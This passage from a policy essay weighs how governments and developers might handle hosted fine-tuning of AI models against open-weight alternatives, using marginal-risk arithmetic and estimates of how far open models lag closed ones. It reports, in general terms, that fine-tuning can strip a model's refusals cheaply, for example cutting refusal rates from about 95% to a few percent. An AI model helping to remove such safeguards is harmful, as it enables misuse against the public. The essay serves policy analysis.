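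| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Yes, for frontier models, but mainly through disclosure | Almost never |
| NIST AI 800-1, first draft | Voluntary guidance | Only in general terms | No |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary framework | No specific provision | No |

The state laws may not last in their current form. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft bill would temporarily override certain state AI laws and set up a federal framework. The bill's supporters would then have to decide whether the federal rules should cover fine-tuning.

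### Three ways to assign responsibility

Williams and colleagues compare three policies for models that downstream developers have modified. They count as downstream developers both companies that fine-tune a model and companies that add tools or other software around it. Governments can combine the policies.

The first option is to regulate downstream developers directly. A government could require them to register, document their changes, test the modified model or restore lost safeguards. Regulators could then act against a company that made a model dangerous, and honest companies would know their legal obligations.

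The drawback is that the rules could apply to a huge number of companies. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models alone grew from over 1,000 organizations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of the year. If a tenth of them fine-tuned a model and spent $10,000 each on registration and tests, the total would be $18 million, mostly for projects that were never dangerous. Such costs fall hardest on small companies, and some might give up fine-tuning or ignore the law. A regulator would also struggle to check so many reports.

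Customers of hosted services can test a fine-tuned model's answers, but they can't inspect its weights or learn exactly how the developer trained it, though a regulator might want them to. If the tests show that the model no longer refuses harmful requests, the customer may have to ask the developer to fix the problem.

The second policy puts duties on the original developer. The developer might have to test what fine-tuning can do to its model, monitor customers' fine-tuning jobs, vet customers, limit how much they can train, or leave a safety margin for likely modifications. There are far fewer original developers to supervise, and several already do some of this.

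But a developer can't foresee every modification, and most of these controls don't work on weights that people have already downloaded. The regulator also has no direct power over a customer who gets around the controls. A developer might set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the parent company isn't allowed to do, though lawmakers could prevent this by holding whoever controls the subsidiary responsible.

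The GovAI researchers also worry that developers would monitor their customers too closely or forbid useful modifications. I think the second worry is especially serious for fine-tuning. A developer that earns little from its fine-tuning service can satisfy any new duty by closing it, which would mostly hurt its customers. OpenAI decided to close its self-serve platform, citing a lack of demand, so a new legal duty might easily lead another developer to do the same.

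The third policy is to add no new regulation and rely on liability law, perhaps with voluntary guidance. People generally have a duty to take reasonable care not to harm others, and courts could apply that duty to companies that fine-tune models. Lawmakers wouldn't have to predict each danger, and companies whose models caused no harm would face fewer costs.

The main difficulty is proving who was at fault. Suppose a fine-tuned tutoring app gives a pupil dangerous advice. The parents would have to find out whether the original model would have given the same answer, whether the tutoring company's data had weakened the model's safeguards, and whether either company should have noticed. The companies have most of the evidence. They may also have signed a contract that makes one of them pay for the other's mistakes. Courts develop liability rules slowly, and compensation is of little use after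 a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for everyone. They say that governments regulating original developers should require those developers to consider how others might modify their models. They would add duties for downstream developers later, if harm from modified models shows a need for them. This caution seems reasonable, since the researchers had found surprisingly few verifiable cases of such harm by March 2025. They suspect this is partly because it's hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

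They also sketch what the later duties might look like. A downstream developer would be covered only if the original model was already under regulation and one of two further conditions applied:

- The company had significantly altered the model's safeguards, intentionally or knowingly.
- It had other reasons to believe that its changes could have created an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer or a large gain in dangerous skills.

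The company would then have to register and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had dealt with the problem. This would identify dangerous modifications better than the one-third rule, because it would cover someone who deliberately removed a frontier model's refusals with ten examples. The researchers suggest a possible exemption if the original developer has shown that the model can't pose an unacceptable risk even without its safeguards. OpenAI tried to show something similar when it tested gpt-oss.

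The word "knowingly" creates a problem when the damage is accidental. A company that tests its fine-tuned model and finds the refusals gone would have to register, but it might avoid that duty by never testing. For hosted models, lawmakers could remove the incentive not to test by requiring the provider to test every fine-tuned version and send the customer the results. OpenAI already tells customers which safety category a blocked model failed, so reporting results for models that pass should take little extra work.

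## Open-weight models as the alternative

Rules for hosted fine-tuning don't apply to anyone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it themselves. The best of these models are now capable enough to be dangerous. By September 2026, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), could write complete hacking exploits by itself. The US House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) reported in November that anyone can remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the committees' figures as about $4,400 to reduce refusals from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

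A developer that withholds fine-tuning of its best model may inconvenience honest customers while preventing very little harm. How much harm it prevents depends on how much more a misuser could do with a fine-tuned closed model than with the best open-weight one.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that the risk to measure when an open-weight model is released is its marginal risk, meaning what the release adds to the risk from closed models and older technology. The same framework can be applied to a hosted fine-tuning service. People can already get open-weight models, so the service's marginal risk is what it adds to the risk from those models.

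The framework has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes. Suppose a developer worries that criminals will fine-tune its model to attack hospital computers. It could apply the steps like this:

1. **Specify the threat.** The developer describes who the attackers are and what they would train the model to do. "Misuse for hacking" is too vague to measure.
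2. **Estimate the existing risk.** It asks how often the same criminals would succeed with an open-weight model that they had fine-tuned as well as they could.
3. **Describe the existing defenses.** Hospitals' backups and security staff help against an attack whichever model the attacker used.
4. **Measure what the service adds.** The developer fine-tunes its own model as a hostile customer would, does the same with the best open model, and compares the two.
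5. **Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against.** For example, the provider may be able to spot an attack and close the account in time.
6. **State the assumptions and uncertainties.** One of these is how many criminals would get past the provider's screening.

The evidence is thinnest for the fourth step. Nearly all published comparisons use models without extra fine-tuning, and even OpenAI's gpt-oss study fine-tuned only OpenAI's models, not the others in the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that research was insufficient to determine the marginal risk of open models for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Researchers have since learned a lot about hacking, but less about biology.

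### How far open models trail closed ones

Several groups have measured the time lag between the best closed models and recent open ones. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index, and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* reports its results for hacking. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared overall performance on December 3. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks each kind of model can finish.

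Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), ran their own tests. AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026 and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* on December 8, 2026.

| Source | What it compared | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
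| Epoch AI | Overall ability | Best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Open models generally | About 4.4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

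The CAISI lags are the times between GLM-5.2's release in June 2026 and the releases of the closed models it matched. The last figure is the time from Claude Mythos 5's release in June to the publication of Kimi's weights in November.

Open models are thus roughly three to six months behind overall and four to seven months behind in hacking. It isn't clear that they are further behind in hacking, since CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. The gap also depends on the test. In AISI's July study, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking problems but almost seven months behind on a simulated attack against a company network, which required planning over many steps.

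The gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI had measured through most of 2025, and has since stayed roughly the same. The danger can still grow while the gap is constant, because both kinds of model keep improving. AISI has seldom seen hacking ability rise as sharply as it did in April 2026 with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. By December, people could download a model that performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three of AISI's simulated networks.

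According to the House committees, the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind no longer holds in cybersecurity. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), written for Anthropic, supports this. It found GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Barry estimates a lag of slightly over six months for the same model. The committees are right that nobody should count on a six-month lead, but six months is still within the range of the estimates.

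All these figures may somewhat misstate the gap in practice. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. But Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar benchmark scores. That would make the real gap longer, especially for unfamiliar work.

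Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for biology. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models around four months ahead, but this may be the general figure rather than a measurement of biology skills. SecureBio maintains a biology index that uses the same method as Epoch AI's, so it could probably calculate the lag in biology.

The lack of an estimate for biology matters because a biological attack could be among the worst uses of a model. An early version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested in April 2026 beat every human expert's score on tests of biological knowledge. If open models are four months behind in biology too, people could download one about as good by the end of the summer. But a developer would be reckless to open a fine-tuning service based on that guess.

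### The models on offer in mid-2026

The lags above apply to the best closed models, which customers mostly couldn't fine-tune. To judge the services that existed, we have to compare open models with the closed models customers could train. Epoch AI's index makes this possible for mid-2026:

| Model | Index score | Who could fine-tune it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 137.6 | OpenAI's existing self-serve customers |
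| o4-mini | 146.9 | OpenAI's existing self-serve customers |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | Microsoft's approved customers |
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | Anyone, since it is an open-weight model |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 156.3 | Google Cloud's customers, from June 15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.2 | No announced offer |

The scores of GPT-5 and Kimi K2.6 were too close to show which model was more capable, because each score is uncertain by several points. Microsoft was therefore vetting customers for a model about as capable overall as one that anyone could download. GPT-5 may still have been more dangerous in particular fields, but its marginal risk was probably small, and GPT-4.1's was even smaller.

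Gemini 3.5 Flash, by contrast, scored nearly five points higher than Kimi K2.6, which is more than half the average gap between the best open and closed models. So the argument that people could get the same capabilities from open-weight models fits OpenAI's and Microsoft's services much better than Google's, even though Google offered only a Flash model.

The argument also applies to a growing number of closed models. Now that Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched Mythos 5 on some of AISI's networks, offering fine-tuning of GPT-5.5 would probably add little hacking risk. The argument doesn't yet apply to GPT-6.2 Astra, which is only a few weeks old.

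### A worked example

Take some invented numbers. Suppose that people who want to commit a certain crime succeed 2% of the time with the best open model, and would succeed 3% of the time with a fine-tuned frontier model. A developer opens a fine-tuning service and all of them apply. Screening turns away 60%, who fall back on the open model. The average chance of success is then:

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 3% = 2.4%

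The service has raised the risk from 2% to 2.4%, or by 0.4 percentage points. Now suppose that open models improve until misusers succeed with them 2.8% of the time, while the hosted model stays the same:

0.6 × 2.8% + 0.4 × 3% = 2.88%

The service now adds only 0.08 points. In general:

added risk = share of misusers admitted × (success with the tuned model − success with the open model)

The total risk is higher in the second case, at 2.88%, even though the service adds less to it. A small marginal risk can mean that the world has become more dangerous for other reasons.

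The added risk falls to 0.08 points only if the developer keeps offering fine-tuning on the same model while open models catch up. If the developer instead offers fine-tuning on each new frontier model the day it is released, the added risk stays near its original size.

Whether an increase of 0.4 percentage points is acceptable depends on the crime. Among 1,000 misusers, it means four more succeed. If each commits a $10,000 fraud, the extra loss is $40,000, which the benefits of a useful service could easily outweigh. Four attacks that each shut down a hospital's computers for a week would be harder to justify.

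### When the gap matters more than the average suggests

For the worst harms, a few months' lead in ability could determine whether an attack succeeds. Suppose a misuser attempting a biological attack succeeds 0.01% of the time with the best open model and would succeed 1% of the time with a fine-tuned frontier model. With the same screening, the service raises misusers' average chance of success from 0.01% to about 0.41%, some forty times the original risk. Open models are almost irrelevant here because they can't yet provide enough help. A small gap on general benchmarks doesn't rule this case out.

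A lead of a few months also helps against hacking because defenders can use the time to find vulnerabilities first. Fasano and colleagues report that members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing found over 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models. A developer that let hostile customers fine-tune its newest model would shorten this head start, even if open models reached the same level six months later.

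The head start is already running out for some kinds of attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 for each of six releases. Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes the wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October as the point when AI's cyber risks started to materialize. Such disclosures may come from defenders, so the wave is weak evidence about what attackers were using. As a more direct example, the House committees cite public reports that someone who broke into several large South Korean financial institutions that autumn used a hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

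Hosted fine-tuning also lets people misuse a model without their own hardware or technical skill. The largest open models have a trillion parameters or more, far too many for an ordinary home computer. In the example, suppose half the misusers can't manage an open model and succeed only 0.5% of the time without the service. The service then raises the average success rate from 1.25% to 1.95%, an increase of 0.7 points instead of 0.4. When the open model's success rate rises to 2.8%, the service still adds 0.54 points, because half the misusers can't benefit from the improvement.

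This reply is weaker than it looks because companies such as Baseten fine-tune and run open models for customers. Someone without expensive hardware can rent it, and may find a provider that checks less carefully than OpenAI or Google. Models that fit on consumer hardware also catch up with the frontier within a year, according to a 2025 Epoch AI analysis. Lack of skill is probably a more lasting barrier than lack of hardware, though AI systems can help with that too.

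Open models may also be more useful to someone with little money who wants to misuse AI. AISI's simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 per run with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek did worse, but a criminal could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude. Comparing the models on the same number of attempts would miss this advantage.

### Developers who cite each other

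Wallace and colleagues' warning about a series of small increases applies to closed developers too, because open and closed developers can each cite the other's releases to justify their own. A closed developer offers fine-tuning because open models are almost as good. An open developer then publishes a slightly better model because customers can already fine-tune the closed one. If each step adds 0.2 percentage points to a misuser's chance of success, five steps raise it from 2% to 3%, even though each developer can truthfully say it added very little.

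The comparison with open-weight models also depends partly on closed developers' choices. The House committees, citing federal investigations, report that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and reproduce their abilities. If this explains much of the open models' progress, American developers are partly setting the standard that they cite as an excuse for offering fine-tuning.

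An absolute limit on danger, like the one described earlier, would keep these small steps from adding up. It would sometimes stop a developer from selling something that people can download anyway. The limit looks pointless if one company adopts it alone, but it works if most companies do.

Open-weight models could also fall further behind the most capable models. The House committees mention reports that the Chinese government has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding problems. People would keep the models they had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind the frontier each month. A fine-tuning service that added 0.08 points when it opened could then add more after its developer upgraded the model.

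### Why American companies use Chinese models

Companies use open models too. The House committees spent seven months investigating why American firms adopt Chinese ones, and concluded that these models are inexpensive, customizable and competitive with leading American systems. According to Bot Mutiny, Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading website for open models. The highest-ranked American open model came tenth in the independent ranking the committees reviewed.

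IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how the three companies in the investigation used the models:

- **Airbnb** runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- **Anysphere** built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding software, on a model from Moonshot AI, the company that makes Kimi.
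- **DoorDash** had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them would take up to six months, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

The committees' second finding lists cost, customization and near-frontier performance together, so it is hard to tell whether customers left closed models in order to fine-tune. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in 2025 that the company relied on Qwen because it was "fast and cheap", according to the committees' April letter to Airbnb.

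In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Airbnb engineers Gibson and Elmalaha explain more fully why the company fine-tunes small models. One such model checks whether content on the site breaks Airbnb's pricing rules. The software calls it thousands of times a minute and needs an answer within 200 milliseconds. Small open models missed subtle distinctions, and better prompts helped only up to a point. After fine-tuning, a very small one matched the frontier models' quality in under 100 milliseconds, at about 1% of the cost. Cost and customization were largely the same reason here, since fine-tuning made a cheap model good enough to use.

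Other companies had similar motives. *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes a customer-service company that was spending $250,000 a month on a single summarization task and replaced GPT with a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Harvey is the most striking case because OpenAI had invested in the company and trained a custom model for it in 2024. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the cost of AI models had pushed Harvey's gross margin from about 50% to minus 50%, meaning it was spending about $1.50 to deliver each dollar of sales. The margin turned positive after Harvey built a model based on China's Kimi K3.

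These companies clearly wanted models they could adapt, but there is little evidence that they left because closed developers refused to let them fine-tune a frontier model. Airbnb and Intercom had both adopted Qwen before OpenAI announced the end of its self-serve platform, when they could still fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini. A fine-tuned GPT-5.5 would have been far too expensive for the work they moved. Anysphere is the most likely exception, since it sells coding software that competes with the frontier developers' products and might well pay to train the strongest model available.

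Cheap hosted fine-tuning of good small models would probably win back more customers than fine-tuning access to frontier models would, but it wouldn't satisfy all of them. A company with its own copy of an open model can keep its data private and use the model for as long as it likes, which matters to customers who have seen OpenAI retire their fine-tuned models.

The chairmen who led the investigation want a national effort to build American open-weight models. That could reduce American companies' dependence on China, but it wouldn't reduce misuse. If the effort produced the best open model in the world, people who wanted to misuse it could download it too. Hosted fine-tuning would then add less risk, but only because the risk without it would already be higher.

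### What customers lose when they leave a hosted service

The provider of a hosted service can monitor its customers' models, so someone who misuses the service risks being caught. They would avoid that risk by running an open-weight model on their own hardware.

In the original example, suppose the provider catches half of the misusers who got through screening, and that they give up because the police now know their names. The average chance of success becomes:

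0.6 × 2% + 0.2 × 3% + 0.2 × 0% = 1.8%

This is lower than the 2% risk without any service. To break even, the provider has to stop only a third of the misusers it admits, or about 7% once the risk from open models reaches 2.8%. The weak point is the assumption that the misusers it catches give up. If they go back to the open model, the average risk is 2.2%, and monitoring can never bring it below 2%. Careful criminals would also avoid a monitored service. Before anyone could rely on this benefit, developers would need to publish how many misusers they catch and what those misusers do next.

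The loss of oversight may matter more for honest customers. When a company fine-tunes an open model on its own servers, no provider tests whether the model still refuses harmful requests. The open model may also have refused fewer of them before fine-tuning. In SecureBio's tests, even the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous biology questions, while the most cautious closed model refused almost all of them.

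Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 honest companies fine-tune a closed model, and that 1% of the resulting models reach the public with badly weakened refusals despite the provider's tests, which makes ten unsafe products. The developer then closes the fine-tuning service. Most of the companies settle for a model that hasn't been fine-tuned, but 300 of them fine-tune an open one, and 5% of those models are unsafe. There are now 15 unsafe products, even though far fewer companies are fine-tuning.

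With these numbers, closing the service reduces accidents only if fewer than 200 of the 1,000 companies move to an open model. Developers could roughly estimate the real share by asking departing customers what they plan to use instead.
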